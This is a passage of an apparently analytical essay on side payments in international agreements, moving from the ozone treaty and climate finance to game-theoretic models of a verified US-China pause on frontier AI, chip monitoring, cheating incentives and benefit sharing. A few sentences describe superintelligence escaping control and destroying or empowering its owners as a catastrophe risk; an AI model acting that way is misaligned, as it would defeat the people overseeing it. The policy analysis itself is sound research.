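These results assume that a dollar buys the same protection whoever spends it. That was untrue for the ozone layer, because spending in the United States could not convert a refrigerator factory in India. It is also untrue when the weakest country's effort determines how well everyone is protected. But a gift without conditions would not get the work done, as in the earlier example of laboratory work. The Fund avoids this problem by paying for specified projects.

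### Agreements that countries have reason to keep

There is no world government to force a country to stay in a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he found that such agreements tend to attract few countries when the gains from full cooperation are large.

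A simple version of his model has ten identical countries. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to every country, and making q units costs a country q²/2. If each country acts only for its own benefit, it makes 1 unit and gets a net benefit of 9.5. If all ten act for their joint benefit, each makes 10 units and gets 50. But if one country left and the other nine kept acting for their own joint benefit, making 9 units each, the country that left would get 81.5, so full cooperation breaks down.

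An agreement among three countries can last. Each member gets 11.5, and each of the seven outsiders gets 15.5. A fourth country would get only 14 if it joined, so it stays out. The agreement achieves very little of what all ten countries could achieve by cooperating.

Trade restrictions can change this. Suppose members and outsiders stop trading, and each country loses 4 for every partner it can no longer trade with. A country that left the full agreement would lose 36 in trade and end up with 45.5 instead of 50, so none leaves. When there are few members, however, a country that joins loses more trade than one that stays out. In this example, the seventh country to join is no better or worse off for joining, and the eighth gains.

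The Montreal Protocol did not take effect until it was ratified by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Once the largest markets had joined, staying out became expensive for other countries.

Barrett applies this reasoning to the ozone treaty in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). The payments covered what poorer countries would have lost by joining, while the trade restrictions removed any gain from staying out. The payments also made the restrictions look fair, so members could more easily threaten to use them. With payments alone, donors would have had a reason to drop out and let others pay. Trade restrictions alone might have forced poor countries to accept a loss, or led large ones such as China and India to stay out and rely on their home markets.

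It is hard to say how much each measure contributed, because members adopted them within a few years of each other while substitutes for CFCs were also improving. The treaty also had the advantage that the United States stood to gain from acting alone. Barrett's earlier essay, *Montreal versus Kyoto* (1999), cites an American government estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country acted. The United States was therefore a "privileged" member in Olson's sense, with good reason to act first and to pay others to follow.

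### Transfers that satisfy every group

Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens were more hopeful about payments. In *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (1997), they proposed that each country be reimbursed for the extra cost of protecting the environment, and that all countries share the total extra cost in proportion to how much each gains from another unit of protection. They showed that, under certain conditions, no country or group of countries could do better on its own.

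Take three countries that value each unit of protection at 3, 2 and 1, with the same costs as in the earlier example. Acting separately, they end up with 13.5, 10 and 5.5. The best joint plan has each country make 6 units of effort, but without payments the third country would then be left with nothing. Under Chander and Tulkens's rule, the first country pays 10, nearly all of which goes to the third. The results are:

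| | Acting separately | Joint plan, no payments | Joint plan with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 13.5 | 36 | 26 |
| Second country | 10 | 18 | 18.3 |
| Third country | 5.5 | 0 | 9.7 |

Every pair of countries would lose by breaking away from the joint plan. The first two, for example, would get 30 between them in their own agreement instead of 44.3.

This depends on what happens after a country leaves. Chander and Tulkens assume that the remaining countries stop cooperating and each acts in its own interest. Barrett assumes that they keep cooperating. If the first two countries kept cooperating, the third would get 10.5 by leaving, more than the 9.7 it gets by staying. An extra payment of a little under 1 would keep it in, and the first country could easily afford this.

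For the ozone layer, Barrett's assumption seems more realistic, since the United States would not have gone back to CFCs just because one small country withdrew. An agreement between the United States and China on frontier AI would probably be closer to Chander and Tulkens's case. If either left, the other would have little reason to keep holding back, and both would return to the race. Fear of that outcome could help keep both countries in the agreement, but it would also make the agreement fragile if either suspected the other of cheating.

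Their rule divides the gains differently from Nash's formula, which splits them equally when countries can pay each other freely. In the earlier example of laboratory work in a poorer country, the richer country would pay 21.3 instead of 24. The poorer country still gains, but only half as much as the richer one, because it values the additional safety half as much.

### What counts as climate finance

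Climate negotiators have promised far more money than the ozone donors, but with less agreement about what the money is for. In 2009 developed countries set a goal of providing and mobilizing $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include most of the donors, counted $83.3 billion in 2020 and $115.9 billion in 2022, so by its count the donors met the goal two years late.

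Many recipients don't accept this count. The secretariat of the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC 2025) reports that governments disagree about whether the donors met the goal even by 2022. They haven't agreed on a definition of climate finance or a method of accounting for it. The charity Oxfam put the true value of the support in 2022 at no more than $35 billion, because much of the money was loans and some went to projects that were only partly about the climate.

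The way loans are counted can greatly change the size of a donor's recorded contribution. Suppose a donor lends $100 million for ten years at 3% interest when the recipient would otherwise have had to pay 8%. The recipient saves the equivalent of about $34 million today. The donor could be credited with the full $100 million or with only the $34 million saving, which is the part of the loan that is effectively a gift. Private investment is even harder to count, because somebody has to judge whether it would have happened without public help.

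The next goal did not settle these arguments. In Baku in 2024, governments agreed on at least $300 billion a year by 2035, as part of a wider aim of $1.3 trillion from all sources. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–22 November 2024* (2024), the $300 billion can come from public, private and "alternative" sources, with developed countries "taking the lead". Unlike the ozone fund, which bills each donor for its share, the goal does not assign shares to countries, so a donor can blame the others for a shortfall.

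Money for adaptation, or coping with the effects of climate change, is particularly short. Asianet Newsable's *Canada, UK Outline Climate Funding Plans as COP31 Talks Expose Divide* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate that developing countries will need $305 billion a year by 2035. International public finance for adaptation was $28 billion to $32 billion in 2024. Governments have agreed to triple adaptation finance. Business Standard's *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks* reports that at their November 2026 meeting in Türkiye, they put off until late 2027 deciding which starting amount to triple. Voluntary funds have also fallen short. *Putting pledges into practice*, from the environment and development research institute IIED, reports that the Adaptation Fund received pledges of $135 million at the 2025 climate summit against a target of $300 million.

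Governments also disagree about who should pay. Chatterjee (2026), in *GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles*, describes a dispute on the board of the Green Climate Fund, the convention's largest fund. Members from developed countries wanted more countries to contribute, but members from developing countries objected. The ozone treaty has the same problem, with less open dispute. China is still an Article 5 country and pays nothing into the Multilateral Fund, although its income per person has risen to about the world average. The treaty's division of countries made sense in 1987 but has stayed in place as the countries on both sides changed.

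### How climate models weigh gains to rich and poor

Economists who model the best climate policy for several regions must decide how much a dollar counts in each. If well-being is the logarithm of income, simply maximizing total well-being for the earlier pair of countries, with incomes of 80 and 13, would mean moving 33.5 from the richer country to the poorer one, so that each had 46.5. Most of that transfer would have nothing to do with the climate.

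Many modellers prevent this with Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. They multiply each region's well-being by a number chosen so that an extra dollar counts the same everywhere. If well-being is the logarithm of income, the weights are the incomes themselves, 80 and 13. Moving money between the countries then no longer raises total weighted well-being, so the model takes the existing distribution of income as given. William Nordhaus and Zili Yang used this kind of weighting in RICE, an influential regional climate model introduced in 1996.

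Changing the weights can reverse a recommendation. Suppose a measure costs the richer country 10 and saves the poorer one 5. With Negishi weights, the measure fails because the loss is larger than the gain. With equal weights, it passes easily because gaining 5 helps a country with 13 much more than losing 10 hurts a country with 80.

In *Negishi Welfare Weights in Integrated Assessment Models* (2011), Elizabeth Stanton objected that modellers may present the method's result as the best policy for the world without telling readers that it treats present inequality as something to preserve. She also argued that the method is inconsistent. The same models assume that an extra dollar matters less to future people because they will be richer, but don't apply this principle when comparing rich and poor people alive today.

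Defenders of Negishi weights reply that climate policy is a clumsy way to redistribute income and that no rich country would accept the transfers that are optimal in an unweighted model. This is a good reason to use the weights when asking what governments might agree to. But the result is still not a neutral estimate of what would be best, and a study that used the weights to divide the cost of AI safety would have the same limitation.

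### How far the comparison with AI holds

The ozone treaty benefited from substitutes for the chemicals it banned. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, and chemical companies could make money by selling the replacement. In some cases the payments led companies to do more than the Fund asked. Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*, a statement from one of the agencies that carry out the Fund's work, describes Brazilian companies that converted extra production lines with their own money.

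Frontier AI has no comparable substitute, so a government that delays a powerful model gives up some of what the model could do. The closest equivalent would be a safety method that doesn't reduce performance. Even good substitutes can cause new problems. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many ozone-destroying chemicals but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them as well. The last deadline for developing countries is 2047.

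Compliance was also fairly easy to measure. Inspectors could count tonnes of CFCs at a limited number of factories, and scientists could check the total in the atmosphere. Even so, the Ozone Secretariat reports an unexplained difference between the emissions countries declare and those scientists observe for HFC-23, a by-product of making another coolant. AI safety has no unit like the tonne, and measuring the air would not reveal a dangerous training run. Arms-control verification is the field to consult on what governments could check instead.

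The incremental cost of AI safety would also be harder to calculate. Suppose a developer postpones a model for three months and asks a fund to pay $5 million for outside testers, $20 million for computing power and $300 million for lost sales. The fund could check the first two amounts against invoices, but the third depends on the developer's forecast, and the developer might have postponed the model anyway. A fund could reasonably pay for testing, secure servers and training for inspectors, but it would struggle to set a fair price for delay.

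HFC-23 also shows the risk of paying too much. Under a carbon market created by an earlier climate treaty, factories in developing countries earned credits for destroying the gas. Michael Wara (2007), in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?*, estimated that the credits would be worth about €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. At that price, a factory could profit from producing more of the gas in order to destroy it. An AI fund that paid a high price for fixing dangerous models could likewise reward developers for building them. Paying only the documented extra cost, as the Multilateral Fund does, reduces this risk.

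It helps that few countries have frontier developers. In Barrett's simple model, an agreement among three countries can last where one among ten cannot, and the largest gains from AI restraint may need only two governments at first. But the number of producers may not stay small, because anyone can copy a model once its files are public, whereas a country that wants CFCs has to keep making or buying them.

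The most serious difference between AI and CFCs is probably their military value. Many governments expect AI to give them something like a lasting advantage over their rivals. Armed forces used halons to put out fires in aircraft and tanks, but no country expected such an advantage from making more CFCs than its rivals. A payment that covers the cost of testing would not compensate a government that thought compliance might make it lose a war. The sums could also be much larger than any in the ozone treaty. One-tenth of one per cent of China's annual output is $19.5 billion, more than four times what the Multilateral Fund has given away since it began.

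Trade restrictions would also be harder to use in an AI agreement. The ozone treaty's members could cut off trade with a small non-member without much economic harm to themselves. The United States and China are each other's main rivals in AI but also large trading partners, so restricting trade would hurt both. Each already limits some of the other's technology for reasons unrelated to safety, so each has fewer new restrictions to threaten, and a promise to lift the existing ones would be less believable.

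A grace period is riskier when serious harm could come sooner. Developing countries had 14 years longer than richer ones to give up CFCs, and the ozone layer could tolerate the additional damage. In Jones's baseline, a catastrophe from AI would come in ten years. If protection depends on the least careful developer, an exemption of even two or three years could remove much of the benefit. A poorer country with a frontier developer should therefore probably meet the same safety deadlines as a richer one, with richer countries helping to pay for the work. Later deadlines would do less harm for countries that only use AI.

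Some AI researchers have drawn directly on the environmental treaties. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with Chinese and foreign contributors, proposes AI development funds through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks. It cites experience with the Global Environment Facility (GEF) as relevant. The GEF pays developing countries for projects with worldwide environmental benefits, and says donors have pledged more than $4.5 billion for its current round.

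The proposed AI funds would pay for research, infrastructure and public data in developing countries, not for the cost of complying with safety rules. They might still help win support for an agreement, much as the Multilateral Fund did. But unless the money were conditional on safety work, it would be closer to the unconditional gift in Warr's example. In a country with its own frontier developers, such a gift could pay for more capable models. The same applies to the fund the United Nations has proposed for building AI capacity.

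The World Internet Conference also recommends dividing responsibilities according to a country's development, technological capacity and governance experience, while making the leading developers responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models. Ethiopia would have light duties under all of these criteria, but the criteria conflict for China. The ozone negotiators faced a milder version of this problem and judged countries by their CFC use per person. A similar test for AI could be based on the computing power or the models a country controls, and governments could update it every few years so that a country's duties changed as its developers caught up.

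## A verified pause between the United States and China

The most detailed proposal for an agreement on frontier AI would have the United States and China slow down together. Inspectors would count chips, much as they could enforce the ozone treaty by counting tonnes of chemicals. The agreement would include enough verification (checks that let each country see whether the other is keeping the agreement) that neither would have to trust the other.

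### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published the proposal in July 2026 and calls it Plan A. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, action by the two governments delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

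The economist Li Gan summarizes the timetable in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Safety research continues during the pause.

The first step is to find the chips. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, explains how in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so auditors could follow every new chip to a licensed data centre. Sales records and the high power use of large data centres would reveal most existing chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of all chips. It calculates that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage from them.

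80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists two further safeguards. The data centres that train frontier models would publish their methods, and each country would hold kill switches for chips the other added after the deal. If the deal broke down, both would lose the computing power they had gained under it.

The plan predicts that China would agree partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. China's gain is also the plan's main political weakness. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that China would get access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Yet a deal that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing. In the online discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's authors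 partly concedes the point, saying that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal, but the United States would have more.

### What each country gains from a pause

Gan uses a game to test whether both countries would accept such a pause and keep to it. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, the two countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and then each decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the race resumes.

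In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the technology is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one of them gets away with a secret advance and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are therefore:

- Each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause.
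- A country that cheats successfully gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.
- Each country gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if they race.
- A country that waits while the other advances gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Each country gains 1.5 more from cooperation than from racing, of which 0.9 comes from lower risk and 0.6 from lower development costs. But each could gain a further 0.7 by cheating, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and without monitoring both countries would advance.

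All these numbers are illustrative. Gan states that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and does not estimate the other inputs from data either.

### Monitoring that both countries will pay for

A country that cheats and gets caught falls back to the race payoff of 1.0. If q is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating does not pay as long as

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q)

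so q has to be at least 32%. That chance depends on how hard inspectors look and how long they have. Let m be the monitoring intensity, meaning the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover an advance in progress. Let w be the response window, the number of months before a discovery comes too late. The chance of discovery within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383.

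Each unit of monitoring costs each country 27, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. This is the participation constraint. It limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring that deters cheating costs no more than either country gains, which requires

w ≥ 0.383 × 27 / 1.5 = 6.9 months

Monitoring can deter cheating in this sense even when cheating would probably succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent their whole gain on monitoring at the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, a cheater would still have about an even chance of success. The agreement holds because cheating has a worse expected outcome than complying, so it would not stop a government that valued victory more than Gan assumes. Racing also remains an equilibrium,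 since neither country gains by pausing alone.

### Why time runs out

The response window comes from a separate model of how fast the follower could catch up. Gan considers a follower that is six months behind the leader and makes 81% of its initial progress by picking up the leader's methods and the rest through its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to pick up as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

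During the pause the two countries' models stay the same, but their stock of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that four times as much computing power doubles the pace of research. A secret programme that begins a year into the pause would therefore start from the same models but do research twice as fast as one that began at the start. The leader would have less time to respond, even though its visible lead had not changed.

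The table uses Gan's figures. The last column shows what remains of each country's gain of 1.5 after it pays for the least monitoring that deters cheating.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring cost for each country | Gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
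| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out at month 18.9, whereas Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. After month 18.9, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

Gan then changes the assumptions one at a time:

| Change | Last month at which both countries support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
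| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer without making cheating more attractive. Gan's simulation suggests that it would cut the risk of a compliant three-year pause by about a third. If the 10% risk in the game falls by that much, the value of cooperating rises from 2.5 to 2.6, and the window that the agreement needs shrinks from 6.9 months to 5.4.

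Unlike the other figures, the 31.8 months for cheaper monitoring marks the point where the game no longer applies, not where support fails. Gan's example is a 36-month pause, and by month 31.8 a secret programme would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

The last row matters most for the United States and China. A follower six months behind with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for the agreement to begin at the original monitoring cost, though it could begin at half that cost. American limits on chip sales to China therefore help in this model by lengthening the response window, even though they make China's government less inclined to trust the United States.

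A freeze on new chips would go further. In Gan's model, catch-up time shrinks during the pause only because computing power grows, so a freeze would stop it from shrinking. Catch-up time would also start at more than 12 months, because that figure assumes the follower's computing power grows while it catches up. But the two countries would forgo the benefits of more chips for ordinary customers. Plan A instead lets computing power grow and relies on the kill switches, which help only after somebody has noticed the cheating.

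The existence of a time limit is more believable than any particular date. When Gan replaces the game's risks with those of the simulation, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader's threat to restart is not believable at first. Even if it caught the follower cheating, the leader would rather keep waiting than join so dangerous a race. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and support then lasts only until month 10.4. In a milder version, where full-speed development by one country has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, support disappears almost immediately because there is less to gain from pausing.

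Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes its paused models. In the simulation, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still reach the final level of AI first, at month 39.6. If strategic position depends instead on reaching that level first, the follower has much less reason to cheat, and the agreement needs less monitoring than the game implies.

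### A side payment for monitoring

Gan assumes that both countries have the same monitoring costs. The following calculation applies Gan's formula to a case that is not in the paper, in which a unit of monitoring costs the leader 27 and the follower 40. The follower's cost might be higher because it has fewer trained inspectors, or because a dollar matters more to a country with less money.

If each country pays its own bill, the follower sets the limit, and the agreement needs a response window of

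0.383 × 40 / 1.5 = 10.2 months

Now suppose the leader can cover part of the follower's bill. The two countries together gain 3 from cooperating and pay 67 for each unit of monitoring, so the window only has to be

0.383 × 67 / 3 = 8.6 months

In the first case, support lasts about six months, because catch-up time is 10.25 months by then. With the side payment, support lasts about a year.

At month 12 the follower's bill would be 1.78, which is 0.28 more than it gains. The leader would have 0.30 left after its own bill, just enough to cover the difference. At the start of the pause no payment would be necessary, although Nash's rule would still have the leader pay about 0.21 to equalize the gains. (These amounts assume that a unit of payoff is worth the same to both countries. If the follower's higher cost comes entirely from a greater need for money, each dollar does more good there than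 it costs the leader, and support lasts about 13 months.)

This money secures consent but doesn't make cheating less tempting, because the countries pay for monitoring before they decide whether to cheat. A reward that the follower receives only after keeping the agreement to the end would also affect that decision. With Gan's original costs of 27 each, if the leader promises the follower 0.2 for complying, pausing is worth 2.7 to the follower and both countries still support the agreement at 24 months. Without the reward, it would have failed five months earlier.

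The leader might prefer to keep the money once the pause was over, so it would have to place the reward with a third party in advance. Promising the reward also makes the leader slightly more tempted to cheat. The result depends on Gan's assumption that the leader's own cheating would take 12 months to succeed at any date. If that time also shrank, the reward would not save the agreement at month 24.

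Payment also does nothing to reduce one of the main risks of verification. Inspectors who check that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may learn things that help their government attack it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who attribute the rarity of arms control to this problem. Gan's game does not include it. A government worried about spying would want better inspection technology, such as devices that reveal only whether a rule has been broken. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that near-term research can reduce both the expense and the security concerns. Halving the monitoring cost in Gan's example does more than the side payment in the calculation above, so joint spending on such research may be a better first use of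 the money.

### Whether restraint needs a reward

Katzke and Futerman reject the assumption behind all of this, that a country would cheat if it could get away with it. They argue that the case for racing depends on superintelligence giving its owner a decisive military advantage, and that such an advantage would make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres first. A system strong enough to defeat a great power could also destroy the country that lost control of it. If the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

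The paper concludes that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. In its example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, though the paper's table swaps these last two numbers. A country with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 to each country, the chance would have to be at least 1 in 2. Verification can therefore be less reliable when both countries have more to lose from a race.

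In Gan's game, the two views differ only in the risk of catastrophe they assign to a country that advances alone. If that risk were 34% instead of 20%, successful cheating would be worth no more than 2.5, and neither country would want to try it. Both would still want some verification for reassurance, but nobody would have to be paid to keep the agreement. Researchers do not know which figure is closer to the truth, and each government's choice depends on what it believes the risk to be.

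Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows that a government that fears catastrophe may still build superintelligence. Suppose the American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would persuade the American government to hold back without any payment.

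Roussel and colleagues allow for both kinds of game. They give a safe victory a value of 1 and vary how bad a catastrophe would be in comparison. For two equally capable and hostile states that know fairly well what winning requires, their formulas give three outcomes:

- Both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it expects the other to.
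- Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

When one state is clearly ahead, the two may disagree about whether to pause. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both states paused or both raced. It will pause even against a racing rival once it considers a catastrophe about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good. The follower will join the pause only once it considers a catastrophe about 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between these thresholds, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

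A side payment is most clearly useful in this situation. If both states consider a catastrophe twice as bad as victory is good, racing against a paused leader raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. By the paper's formulas, the follower gains about 0.09 by racing and the leader loses about 0.37, so any payment between these amounts would leave both better off with a joint pause. A promise to share the benefits could achieve the same thing. The follower would join if losing safely were worth at least 34% as much as winning. Currie's race model gave a similar result, with a better outcome for the loser making everyone safer. (The payment and the 34% are calculations from the formulas of Roussel and colleagues and do not appear in their paper.)

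Roussel and colleagues think that governments are coming to see a catastrophe as worse, which would make a pause more likely. They cite the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, polls in which most Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the safety institutes that several governments have created. This is good evidence of growing concern among researchers and the American public, but much weaker evidence about the leaders who would have to sign an agreement, and almost none of it concerns China.

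### Restraint without an agreement

Rivals might also slow down just because each watches the other. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that developers pace their progress to let safety research catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two competing firms would do this without a government or a contract. In their model, the danger depends on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research.

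The firms compare the growth they give up with the risk of disaster they avoid. Suppose each firm's profits would grow by 10% a year if they all raced, and safety research can keep up with half that speed. Slowing to the safe pace then lowers each firm's profit growth by 5 percentage points a year. By the paper's formula, the firms would do better by slowing down together only if racing carried a yearly risk of disaster above 5%.

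Even then, each may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing can last when the risk is low, and only pacing can last when it is high. In between, either can last, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its best system for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Gan's response window raises the same difficulty, and in both models earlier discovery makes restraint easier to sustain.

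The firms in this model care only about their profits. Governments that also cared about their citizens' lives would find pacing easier to sustain, though governments that wanted military superiority might find it harder. The model involves no payments between the parties, which suggests that side payments are least necessary when both sides expect a serious and fairly immediate danger.

### Long agreements and slow negotiations

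This kind of restraint depends on countries expecting to cooperate for decades, because they then have more to lose by cheating today. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) showed that the same expectation can make an agreement harder to reach, because countries have more reason to hold out for better terms when those terms will last for decades.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the better of two possible deals is worth $10 billion a year more to a country, and each year without a deal costs it $20 billion. If the deal will last two years, the better terms are worth $20 billion, so the country would accept a delay of at most one year. If the deal will last ten years, it would accept up to five. Its rival may reason the same way, and each may then wait for the other to give in.

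Delay is more harmful in negotiations over an AI race than in most others, because the danger grows while the diplomats talk. That should encourage both governments to settle quickly, but one that believes it is about to pull ahead may expect better terms next year, and the other may refuse to sign before it has caught up.

Gan's results and Fearon's argument both partly support a short first agreement with scheduled renewals. In Gan's example, a one-year pause is well within what both countries would support, and neither would fix its share of control for decades. But a country may cheat near the end if it doubts the other will renew. Renewal also gives the poorer country a regular chance to ask for more money, and the richer one a chance to stop paying. Gan's game covers a single round of decisions, so it cannot show which of these effects would be larger.

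Plan A aims to finish the necessary safety research within a decade or two, because a pause agreement may not last longer. Alexander notes that the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades before the last one broke down, but that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years.

### US–China diplomacy in December 2026

The two governments are talking about AI but have not agreed to limit it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they decided at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin a new round of safety talks. The first round took place in the United States in September. The Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from UDN.

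President Trump and President Xi met at the White House the same month. They agreed to a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), which quotes Reuters. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

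The announced terms of the September accord contain no limit on training, no count of chips, no inspections and no payments. The alert channel is also incomplete. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel could help with accidents, which a government may want to report quickly. It would do little about a secret advance, because the cheating country would have to report itself.

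After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On the same trip, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and rejected any "globalist regulation" of it.

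Some of the plans for the dialogue could still matter. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange resembles the matched safety research that lengthens the pause in Gan's example, though without the verification. It would also cost little and reveal less than an inspection would. The governments scheduled the next round of talks for November 27.

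The two countries are still competing over chips. The United States lets China buy Nvidia's H200 processors under licence but blocks more advanced ones, and the Commerce Department has added restrictions on the use of advanced chips through data centres in other countries. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own supply. If that effort succeeds, the United States will have less to offer in return for restraint, and China will be closer to an equal follower. In Gan's example, a pause with such a follower can begin only if monitoring becomes much cheaper.

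## Offering access to AI in return for restraint

A government that wants another country to hold back can offer computing power, the use of its AI systems or a share of future profits instead of cash. These are still side payments, but unlike cash, some could make the recipient a stronger competitor, and the giver can switch others off at any time.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses "benefit sharing" to mean efforts to widen or speed up other countries' access to the benefits of AI. It groups these efforts by what a country or company shares.

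### What a leading country can share

The first option is to share the computing power, data, trained engineers and details of how to train models that developers need to build AI. This appeals most to governments that want their own AI industry and don't want to depend on foreign companies, but it also raises the most concern about security. Sharing one resource without the others may do little good, since a country with few engineers can't make much use of chips.

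A leading country can also share access to finished systems, through an app, a downloadable model or an API (a connection that lets a customer's software use a model running on the provider's computers). People who want faster economic development tend to favour this, because a clinic or a farm can use a model built elsewhere. Price can still be an obstacle. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Subsidies or regional prices would help, but about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet.

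Sharing the financial proceeds gives recipients the most freedom, because they can spend money on schools or hospitals as easily as on AI. Governments could tax AI companies and increase foreign aid, or a public fund could buy shares in the companies and pay out the dividends. But the record of foreign aid is discouraging. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

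Leading countries may also offer any of these to win customers for their companies, gather support for export controls, or persuade other governments to adopt safety rules.

### Aid and conditional offers

Sharing AI as aid can look the same from outside as sharing it in return for restraint, until the recipient refuses to accept safety rules. A donor that wants to improve health care in Ethiopia should keep paying for the clinics' AI tools anyway. A government that shares AI in return for restraint has to stop, because otherwise the recipient would have no reason to keep its side of the bargain.

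The two purposes, aid and restraint, are also best served by offering access to different countries. Aid does the most good in poor countries, most of which have no frontier developers and so have little AI development to restrain. These countries can still refuse to host a developer that is avoiding another country's rules, but the largest risks come from the countries that need aid least.

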